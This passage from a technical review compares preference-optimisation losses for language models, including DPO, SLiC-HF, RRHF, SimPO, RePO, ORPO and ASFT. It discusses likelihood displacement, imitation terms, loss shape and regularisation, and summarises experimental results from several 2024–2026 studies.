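This is the shift test applied to a single pair, and the fall changes only the imitation term. DPO's reference model doesn't help, because its two log-probabilities are constants and the margin still depends only on the difference between the policy's two.

The result is consistent with DPO's link to the KL-regularised optimum, which assumes comparisons that connect all possible responses. When these two responses lose probability, other responses gain it, and comparisons with those responses would reveal the change. But a real dataset usually compares only a few of the possible responses to a prompt.

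### Falling likelihood of preferred responses

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, describe frequent reports that DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which makes text unlike the training data more likely. They call the underlying problem likelihood underdetermination, meaning that the loss fixes the gap between the two log-probabilities but not their level.

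The loss permits the fall but doesn't by itself cause it. If a model had a separate adjustable logit for each response, every DPO step would make the preferred response more probable. In a neural network, however, all responses share the same weights. Guo and colleagues list three explanations from earlier research:

- The model represents the two responses similarly, so lowering one also lowers the other.
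- Updates change the two probabilities by unequal proportions.
- Pushing down an unlikely response sends most of the freed probability to whatever the model already considers most likely, which researchers call the squeezing effect.

They add that forgetting may contribute. After SFT, both responses are far more probable than random text, so general forgetting tends to lower their probabilities. Once the gap between the two probabilities is wide, the loss does nothing to raise them again.

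A small calculation shows how the first two explanations can combine. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A step on a SLiC-HF or DPO pair moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻. To first order, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

preferred: g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻

Suppose g⁺·g⁺ = 1, g⁺·g⁻ = 1.5 and g⁻·g⁻ = 3. The log-probability of the preferred response changes by −0.5 and that of the rejected response by −1.5. The margin grows by 1, as the loss requires, but the preferred response still becomes less likely. This can happen only when the two gradients have a positive dot product and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

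### The imitation term as a remedy

Adding an imitation term on the preferred response changes the direction of the step. While SLiC-HF's hinge is active, the weights move along (1 + λ)g⁺ − g⁻. With the same gradients, the changes are:

| Imitation weight λ | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

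A weight of 0.5 is enough to stop the decline here, but a weight of 2 also stops the ranking from improving. Guo and colleagues similarly warn that adding supervised terms to DPO may compromise the original purpose of the alignment.

Their alternative starts by rewriting DPO's expected loss, apart from a constant, as

−β E[s(y) log π(y | x)] + ½ E[KL(½ ‖ σ(m))]

Here s(y) is a response's average win rate minus one half, and m is the DPO margin between two responses. The first part raises the log-probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The second part measures how far the win probability implied by m is from one half, so it holds the policy near the reference model. Because s(y) averages to zero, lowering the log-probability of every labelled response by the same amount leaves the first part unchanged. Only the second part can prevent such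 a fall, and only if it includes responses outside the labelled data, but ordinary DPO estimates it from the labelled pairs alone.

Guo and colleagues' method, PRO (unrelated to Preference Ranking Optimization), treats all unlabelled responses as one large response, whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. At the optimum, if one exists, the ratio of policy to reference probability is higher for a preferred response than for this group, and lower for a rejected response. With a single pair, the preferred response must therefore be more probable than under the reference model, because otherwise the policy's probabilities would sum to less than 1. The method still can't control how probability moves within the unlabelled group. Guo and colleagues report results comparable to or better than DPO's.

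The experimental evidence for an imitation term is mixed. It helped slightly in the original SLiC, and the follow-up to SLiC-HF dropped it without a significant loss. *RePO* includes an indirect test of unwanted drift, which measures accuracy on school mathematics problems after training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences. Different reward models ranked the responses in the two datasets:

| Method | Imitation term | First dataset | Second dataset |
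|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| RRHF | yes | 66.1% | 58.7% |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| CPO | yes | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| DPO | no | 49.8% | 73.0% |
| IPO | no | 58.2% | 76.1% |
| SimPO | no | 50.7% | 71.3% |
| RePO | no | 66.5% | 69.4% |

CPO combines a logistic loss on plain log-probabilities with an imitation term. On the first dataset, the methods with an imitation term lost at most 3 points, while DPO, IPO and SimPO lost between 10 and 19. RePO lost only 2 points without an imitation term, so its flat region may have given similar protection. On the second dataset the pattern disappeared, and RRHF lost the most points. An imitation term can apparently protect existing skills from damage by the preference data, but not reliably.

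### The reference model as a source of drift

Building the reference model into the score can also move the policy away from a starting point that was already good. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference model that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any loss in DPO's general family that improves the policy on the poor prompts must make the policy worse on the ideal ones.

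DPO's margin is zero whenever the policy equals the reference model, whatever people prefer. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, and the reference model already gives A a probability of 60%. DPO's optimal policy raises this to 69% with β = 1 and to 99% with β = 0.1. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that as β approaches zero, DPO puts all the probability on the single most preferred response, provided no preference is unanimous.

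Whether this counts as a fault depends on the goal. The theorem assumes the ideal policy reproduces the variety in people's preferences. RLHF maximises reward, so it is supposed to favour A more strongly than people do, up to the limit set by β.

### How the shape of the loss sets the regularisation

β isn't the only thing that sets this limit. Tang and colleagues analyse how the convex function f affects the strength of regularisation in the GPO family, where the loss on a pair is f(βρ) and ρ is the difference between the two log-ratios. Near the start of training ρ is small, and

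f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½ f″(0)β²ρ²

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term rewards the model for favouring the preferred response more than the reference model does. The third term penalises any departure from the reference model's relative probabilities. To this approximation, each smooth loss behaves like IPO with β multiplied by |f″(0) / f′(0)|. The multiplier is 1 for the squared, exponential and truncated quadratic losses and ½ for the logistic and Savage losses. The hinge loss is linear near zero, so its third term is zero and only the corner at ρ = 1/β limits the departure.

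The tail of the loss matters more as the margin grows beyond zero. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses still favor a larger margin, but their gradients shrink. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses have zero gradient once the margin passes a threshold, and the squared loss penalizes a margin that exceeds its target.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, A, B and C, that are equally probable under the reference model. A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. With β = 1, the first three losses end up giving A all the probability. The other three stay closer to the reference model. The squared loss is lowest when A has 56% of the probability. The hinge loss reaches zero when the log-probability of A is 1 above that of B, and that of B is 1 above that of C, which gives A 67%.

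The penalty in the third term still differs from PPO's KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀) equals the average gradient of ½ρ² over pairs sampled from the current policy, but GPO losses apply this squared penalty to pairs from the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the data compare only A with B. A policy with probabilities of 4%, 4% and 92% has a squared penalty of zero on that pair but a KL divergence of 1.22 from the reference model.

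Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the squared penalty while training a summarisation model. The two moved together at high β, where the policy stayed near its starting point, but the link was much weaker at low β. Even where they moved together, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is true in absolute terms, but both quantities changed by a factor of about 100.

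### Win rate against KL divergence

Tang and colleagues tested how this affects quality in a controlled summarization experiment. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, the "golden" judge, relabelled the training pairs, so the labels were correct by definition. The team trained smaller policies with each loss over a wide range of β, for 20,000 steps at two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, they measured the KL divergence and the win rate against a strong policy trained online with the same judge.

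For every loss, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell, as the policy over-optimised the preference data. Peak win rates were similar and came at similar KL divergences. What differed was the β needed to get there:

| Loss | Behaviour at large margins | β at the best win rate | KL divergence at high β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | pushes back | about 1 | lowest |
| Truncated quadratic | flat | about 1 | lowest |
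| Hinge | flat | about 10 | intermediate |
| Logistic, exponential, Savage | keeps pushing | about 10 | highest |

The exponential and truncated quadratic losses have the same multiplier near zero but ended up in different groups, so the curvature at the start doesn't by itself predict the measured drift. The losses differed little at low β. The logistic loss with β = 0.01 easily reached a large KL divergence and a poor win rate, whereas β = 100 kept the policy too close to its starting point.

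A second experiment used the original human labels and had PaLM 2 compare 2,000 summaries with those of the SFT model. The losses again performed about equally well, but the best β was between 0.1 and 1. The hinge loss stops increasing the log-ratio difference at 0.1 when β = 10 and at 10 when β = 0.1, so the best stopping point depended heavily on the data and the judge.

These results suggest that changing the loss mostly changes the effect of a given β, and that a developer can often get the same trade-off by adjusting β or stopping earlier. However, they apply to losses on log-ratios, not to the original SLiC-HF or RRHF.

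### RePO's return to the hinge

*RePO* makes a stronger claim for the flat region: it improves training by filtering out easy pairs. Its loss is

max(0, γ − m)

where m is the difference in average log-probability per token. This is SimPO with a hinge in place of the logistic loss, and there is no reference model or imitation term. With γ = 0 it is the same as RRHF's ranking term on a pair, so RePO effectively restores the margin that RRHF dropped.

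SimPO weights each pair by σ(β(γ − m)). With β = 10, the weight is 0.73 when m is 0.1 below the target γ and 0.27 when it is 0.1 above. With β = 100, these weights are almost exactly 1 and 0, and RePO is the limit as β goes to infinity. SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10. In a 467-step RePO run with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs with no gradient rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400.

The RePO paper compares the methods on AlpacaEval 2, using win rates with length control:

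| Starting model | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, first dataset | 26.9% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, second dataset | 33.9% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 20.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.1% | 70.4% | 72.4% | 73.6% |

RePO's lead over SimPO ranges from 0.2 to 2.9 points, so its main practical advantage may be having one setting to tune instead of two. On Arena-Hard, RePO led in two of the four cases, tied with DPO in one, and trailed CPO on Mistral, scoring 20.3% against 23.8%, although CPO's answers tended to be about 50% longer. The much larger gap between RePO and SLiC-HF can't be attributed to the imitation term alone, because SLiC-HF also uses total log-probabilities instead of averages.

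Performance rose and then fell as the cutoff γ increased across six values from 0 to 1, and the final runs used 0.4 or 0.6. This weakens the paper's theoretical argument because the best values were above 0, while the argument applies to γ = 0. At that value, the hinge has its corner at zero and is the tightest convex approximation to counting misordered pairs.

The paper also proposes the average margin during training as a replacement for KL divergence that takes little compute. The margin tracked performance well in these experiments, but it can't detect when the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, as in the example where they drop from −40 and −42 to −60 and −62.

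### The information a flat region discards

The drawback of a flat region is that slight and strong preferences have the same target, as the earlier calculation of the hinge's optimum showed. Tang and colleagues note that the squared loss instead recovers a response's average win rate against the responses in the data, even if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

This matters most when a developer has repeated labels or reliable reward scores, because a fixed cutoff doesn't use the information in them.

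The RePO paper acknowledges a related weakness, that all pairs below the cutoff γ count equally however far below it they are. Its variant RePO++ restores SimPO's gradual weights below γ and keeps the zero gradient above it. Applied to DPO and SimPO on two models, RePO++ beat the plain cutoff in only 6 of 12 comparisons. It also doesn't recover how strong each preference is, because its weights depend on the policy's current margin and every pair still stops contributing to the gradient at the same γ.

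## How ranking losses compare with PPO and DPO in experiments

Researchers who used RRHF and SLiC-HF as baselines in 2024 mostly found them weaker than DPO, and one group found RRHF much weaker than PPO. These comparisons varied several things at once, such as the training responses, the model that labelled them and the tuning effort. A 2026 study holds most of these fixed but tests newer losses instead of RRHF and SLiC-HF.

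### RRHF and PRO beside PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data using RRHF, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. Iterative DPO trains on the model's own responses after a reward model has labelled them. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the trained models' responses. GPT-4 also compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred replies on 100 prompts. It judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

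| Method | Average reward | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28 | 33 | 39 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37 | 26 | 37 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 | 21 | 24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55 | 18 | 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 | 21 | 22 |

RRHF and PRO ended slightly below the SFT model's reward. In the RRHF paper, RRHF matched PPO on the same dataset, but that PPO run used borrowed settings. Better PPO tuning can't explain the whole reversal, because Xu and colleagues' plainest PPO, with a small batch and none of their refinements, already reached 0.706. The strength of the KL penalty mattered more. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's reward to 0.629 and DPO's to 0.597, which shrank PPO's lead from 0.107 to 0.032.

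It is harder to judge whether the test was fair to RRHF, because the paper's appendix lists training settings for DPO and PPO but none for RRHF or PRO. Readers can't tell how many responses RRHF ranked per prompt or where they came from. In the original RRHF experiments, training on only the dataset's two replies made Alpaca worse, so a poor result would be expected if Xu and colleagues trained RRHF the same way.

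The source of the responses explains much of DPO's deficit. Iterative DPO closed 63% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO, although its win rate against the dataset's replies did not improve. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred PPO on 36 prompts, iterative DPO on 28 and neither on 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

Comparing the methods on programming tasks avoids reward model errors, because test cases show whether a program works. On introductory problems from the APPS benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO, with five attempts per problem. PPO's lead depended on tuning, since the plainest version solved only 18.0%. Xu and colleagues did not run RRHF or PRO on these tasks.

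They also prove that DPO can accept policies that PPO would rule out. In their example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each and never produces a third, and the data compare only the first two. A policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 10%, the other 0% and the third 90% reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. An imitation term on the preferred response would rule out this policy, since its SFT loss is 2.30 and a policy that always gives the preferred response has a loss of zero. RRHF has such a term but did worse than DPO, so this weakness doesn't predict the order of the methods in the experiment.

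### RRHF and SLiC-HF as baselines for SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tested both methods with more careful tuning, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two setups. In the Base setup, they ran SFT themselves and then trained on existing pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In the Instruct setup, they started from released chat models, sampled five responses per prompt, and kept the best and worst as ranked by the model PairRM.

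For every method they searched four learning rates. They also tried four imitation weights for RRHF, four weights and four margins for SLiC-HF, and three values of β for DPO, and they report the best result for each. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, in per cent:

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
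|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| RRHF | 11.6 / 5.8 | 25.3 / 18.1 | 12.1 / 6.3 | 31.3 / 26.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 / 7.3 | 24.1 / 18.9 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 26.9 / 26.2 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

RRHF improved on SFT in every column, unlike in Xu and colleagues' experiment. DPO still beat RRHF and SLiC-HF on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups, by between 1.5 and 13.4 points. The two older methods beat DPO only on Arena-Hard with Mistral Instruct. The SLiC-HF figures of 26.9% and 24.1% match those in the RePO paper's table, so the two papers probably report the same runs and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

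Within each column, the starting model, the pairs and the judge stay the same. Instruct scores are higher than Base scores, but the two settings differ in both the starting model and the source of the pairs, so we can't tell which difference raised the scores. Meng and colleagues also report that ranking the samples with a stronger reward model improved results significantly further.

The comparison also trained RRHF on only the best and worst of five responses, although five responses give ten pairs. It therefore didn't test RRHF's ability to learn from a longer ranking, which was part of the original argument for the method.

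Mistral Base started at 28.1% accuracy on school mathematics problems. Training with RRHF lowered this to 4.8% and training with DPO lowered it to 21.8%, while SLiC-HF raised it to 33.7%. With Mistral Instruct, all three stayed within 3 points of the starting model's 40.5%. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO, another loss with an imitation term, keeps its mathematical ability because of that term. RRHF also has an imitation term, so its drop shows that the term is not enough to preserve this ability, at least at whatever weight gave the best chat results.

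### Loss shape, length and the reference model

Meng and colleagues also tested CPO, which is close to SLiC-HF with a logistic loss in place of the hinge, and two reduced versions of SimPO. Sorting the Mistral results by component helps to separate their effects:

| Method | Score | Function of the margin | Imitation term | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log-ratio | logistic | no | 15.1 | 26.8 |
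| SimPO | average log-probability | logistic with target | no | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO, no target | average log-probability | logistic | no | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| RRHF | average log-probability | hinge at zero | yes | 11.6 | 25.3 |
| SimPO, no length normalisation | total log-probability | logistic with target | no | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| CPO | total log-probability | logistic | yes | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| SLiC-HF | total log-probability | hinge with margin | yes | 10.9 | 24.1 |

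Replacing the hinge with a logistic loss makes little difference here. SLiC-HF and CPO differ by at most 1.1 points with Mistral and 2.0 with Llama 3. Removing length normalisation from SimPO lowers its results by 9.6 and 13.0 points. Meng and colleagues found that the model then wrote long, repetitive answers. SLiC-HF therefore probably does worse than DPO more because of its score, a plain sum of log-probabilities, than because of its hinge.

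DPO also sums log-probabilities, but subtracting those of the reference model cancels part of the effect of length. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

RRHF trails SimPO without a target margin by more than 5 points in both setups, although the two use the same score up to a constant. They differ in that RRHF adds an imitation term and its hinge loss reaches zero once the preferred response scores as high as the other. SimPO does better with a target margin, which suggests that stopping at a tie explains part of the gap, but the table doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

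The judge's bias toward long answers can also change how the methods rank. With Mistral Instruct, CPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.8%, ahead of DPO's 24.9% and SLiC-HF's 24.6%. With length control, CPO fell to 23.8%, the lowest of the three. On Arena-Hard, which had no length control in these experiments, CPO beat every other method, including SimPO.

The source of the pairs matters as well as the loss. In the experiments described earlier, Liu and colleagues used the same hinge loss throughout and got much better results from sampled pairs than from existing human comparisons, but the labels also differed because a ranker judged the sampled pairs. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Liu and colleagues' rejection sampling can also improve DPO.

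### Eight losses in one training setup

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried to remove the procedural differences that make such results hard to interpret. Some methods start from an SFT model, while others add an SFT loss to the preference loss and train a base model in one stage. Only some have a parameter β that scales the score. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method a separate SFT stage, dropped the SFT loss from the preference stage, and added β where it was missing.

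The paper's main comparison covers eight losses. Four of them (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise and depend on the difference between two scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT), which the paper calls pointwise, contain terms that push each response's score towards a target or in a fixed direction, regardless of the other response's score. Only the first group passes this report's shift test.

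For the chat experiments, they ran SFT on about 208,000 conversations from UltraChat and then trained on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For mathematics, they trained Qwen 2.5 models on 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and checked the final answers automatically, so no judge was involved. Within each experiment, the pairs, labels and starting model were the same for every loss. The first two result columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two give average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, all in per cent:

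| Method | Type | Score | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 5.02 | 10.27 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | log-ratio | 11.43 | 26.82 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | log-ratio | 11.24 | 28.18 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | average log-probability | 10.56 | 27.65 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | log-odds | 10.67 | 28.25 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
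| APO-Zero | pointwise | log-ratio | 10.36 | 23.15 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | log-ratio | 10.33 | 23.21 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | log-ratio | 10.62 | 23.19 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | log-odds | 10.63 | 20.82 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

With Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by 5.1 points on average. The four pairwise losses scored within 1.4 points of one another, with standard deviations of about 0.8. ORPO's narrow first place may be luck, because its three best configurations averaged 25.7%, below IPO's 27.1%. The two groups also separated with Mistral 7B and, on mathematics, with Qwen 14B. With Qwen 7B the groups overlapped, and with Llama 3B they differed by only 0.5 points. On Reddit summaries, a fairly easy task for the 3B model, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons and a pointwise loss came first.

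There are 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four. With Llama 8B, the actual grouping produced the largest gap of any split, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. This held on AlpacaEval 2, on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, where a different judge, Kimi K2.5, graded the answers. The result applies only to these eight methods, which are not a random sample of all possible losses.

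The researchers tried many settings, but more for some methods than for others. For Llama 8B, they tried six values of β and three learning rates for DPO, nine and four for NCA, and seven and one for SimPO. Larger searches find higher scores, especially when the best settings are picked on the benchmarks themselves, as they were here. But SimPO did well with the smallest search and NCA did poorly with one of the largest, so unequal tuning doesn't seem to explain the gap.

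Tuning mattered at least as much as the type of loss in other experiments. Adding β to ASFT and searching over it raised its win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 43.4 points on summaries. Comparing ASFT without β to tuned DPO would therefore have shown a large difference between the losses, most of it due to the missing parameter.

### One score in two kinds of loss

The pairwise and pointwise groups also differ in how they score responses. Two of the four pairwise losses normalise for length, but only one pointwise loss does. A cleaner test keeps the score the same and changes only how it enters the loss.

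ORPO and ASFT allow such a test. Both use the log-odds

s(x, y) = log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the response's length-normalised probability, or the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Without their SFT terms, and with β = 1, the losses on a pair are

ORPO: −log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))

ASFT: −log σ(s(x, y⁺)) − log σ(−s(x, y⁻))

Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. Lowering both scores by 0.1 leaves ORPO's loss unchanged but reduces ASFT's by about 0.06.

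Since σ(s) = p, the ASFT loss equals −log p⁺ − log(1 − p⁻). The first term is an ordinary imitation loss, averaged over tokens, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected response independently of the chosen one. ASFT therefore keeps the imitation loss but replaces the ranking term with one that fails the shift test.

Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's, and infer that minimising ASFT's loss also minimises ORPO's. That doesn't follow, because lowering an upper bound need not lower the quantity it bounds. For example, raising p⁺ from 0.13 to 0.6 and p⁻ from 0.0625 to 0.4 lowers ASFT's loss from 2.10 to 1.02 but leaves ORPO's at 0.37.

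They repeated the test on mathematics with two more scores. AlphaPO's score has an extra parameter α and approaches SimPO's average log-probability as α goes to zero. The forward-KL score is −β times the reference model's probability of the response divided by the policy's. The accuracies in per cent are:

| Score | Qwen 7B, pairwise | Qwen 7B, pointwise | Qwen 14B, pairwise | Qwen 14B, pointwise |
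|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise loss did better in all six comparisons, by less than 1 point with the smaller model and by 0.9 to 2.4 points with the larger one. With Llama 8B, ORPO led ASFT by 7.4 points.

The paper concludes that the type of loss is the main cause of differences in quality and the score is secondary. This holds for the choice between log-ratios and log-odds, but other choices of score can matter more than the type of loss. With Qwen 14B, the forward-KL score does 4.4 points worse than DPO's log-ratio in the same pairwise logistic loss, which is a larger gap than any between the two types of loss on mathematics.

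### Prompt bias and model capacity

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by prompt bias, their term for the average score of the responses to each prompt. A pairwise loss has no gradient in the direction that shifts all of a prompt's scores equally, which is the shift test in terms of derivatives. A pointwise loss usually does, so the model uses part of its capacity to adjust score levels that don't affect the ranking.

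They tested this with a small neural network that takes two numbers, one for the prompt and one for a response's quality. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to the quality of both responses for about half of the prompts, so a pair with qualities of 0.1 and −0.1 becomes 1.0 and 0.8. With a pairwise loss, the network can rank every pair correctly if its output rises with quality. A pointwise loss pushes scores to be positive for preferred responses and negative for rejected ones, so the network has to put the cutoff at 0 for some prompts and at 0.9 for others.

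Without bias, all the losses were equally accurate. With bias, the results depended on the network's hidden layer size. The two groups of losses overlapped with one hidden unit, separated clearly with three, and converged again above four. Gorbatovski and colleagues compare these sizes to Llama 3B on chat data, Llama 8B on chat data and Llama 3B on summaries, respectively.

The toy result is solid, since it averages 1,000 runs per setting, but the evidence that it extends to language models is weaker. The tasks were labelled "too hard", "intermediate" or "easy" after the results were known, and the paper has no independent measure for labelling a new task. Measurements on the trained models fit the explanation for Llama 8B, where the pairwise losses left more prompt bias in place, but were mixed in the other two cases.

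### Adding the imitation term back

The same study includes an experiment that bears more directly on RRHF and SLiC-HF. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback's preferred responses and then applied each preference loss, with and without an SFT loss on those responses:

| Preference loss | Without SFT loss | With SFT loss |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 24.1% | 13.4% |
| ASFT | 16.4% | 11.4% |
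| DPO | 23.4% | – |

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scores 6.7% or slightly above. Both columns use the same data and starting model, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for each. Adding the imitation term nearly halved ORPO's score. ORPO with that term has the same structure as SLiC-HF, since both losses combine a function of a score difference with imitation of the preferred response.

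Two features of the design limit how far this result generalizes. The model had already learned from the same preferred responses during SFT, so it had little left to learn from the extra imitation term. That term may also have been too strong. If both responses have an average token probability of 0.5 and the two terms have equal weight, each term pushes the preferred response up with the same force. As the preferred response becomes more likely than the other, the ranking term's push weakens relative to the imitation term's. In the one-stage runs, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the weight on the ranking term from 0.1 to 1, and 1 worked best, so a higher weight might have done better. BRIO worked best with a weight of 100 on ranking, and SLiC-HF's own imitation term didn't cause comparable damage.

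### Whether the pairwise form predicted performance

The matched comparisons by Gorbatovski and colleagues test the weak sense of the form, which requires only that a loss depend on differences between per-response scores. With Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, losses of this form did better than other losses that used the same score. With the smaller models, whether a loss had this form predicted little about how well it did. The result fits the theory's account of what each loss ignores, but the theory alone does not predict how large the gap is or in which models it appears.

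Cal-DPO is the pointwise method most like SLiC-HF. It combines a DPO-style ranking term with two squared terms that pull each response's score towards a fixed target. With Llama 8B it scored 3.6 points below DPO. Unlike an imitation term, though, the squared terms also act on the rejected response and stop moving a score once it reaches its target.

Fitting the form in the strong sense, where the score is the reward implied by the KL-regularised problem, was not associated with consistently better results in the main comparison. DPO and IPO, which meet that condition, averaged 27.5% with Llama 8B and 32.5% with Qwen 14B. SimPO and ORPO, which don't, averaged 28.0% and 32.1%. The reference model seemed to help when there was little SFT data. When Gorbatovski and colleagues cut the SFT data to between 1% and 5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses. With 10% of the data,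 all the methods reached at least 95% of the result they got with the full dataset.

None of the three studies trains RRHF or SLiC-HF both with and without its imitation term while keeping everything else the same. Xu et al. and Meng et al. compare whole methods, so the score, the function of the margin and the imitation term all change at once. Gorbatovski et al. control for more, but they leave out RRHF, SLiC-HF, PPO and GRPO, and say their conclusions don't automatically extend to training on fresh samples.

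### Where these losses remain in use

The original methods now appear mainly as baselines, but other losses reuse parts of them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the training library TRL still offers the hinge loss in the log-ratio version described earlier. SimPO uses RRHF's average log-probability as its score, and both CPO and ORPO combine ranking with imitation, with ORPO doing so in a single stage.

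Training without a reference model also saves resources. Meng and colleagues found that on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO ran in about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. They note that DPO could use as little memory if the reference model were run separately from the main training step.
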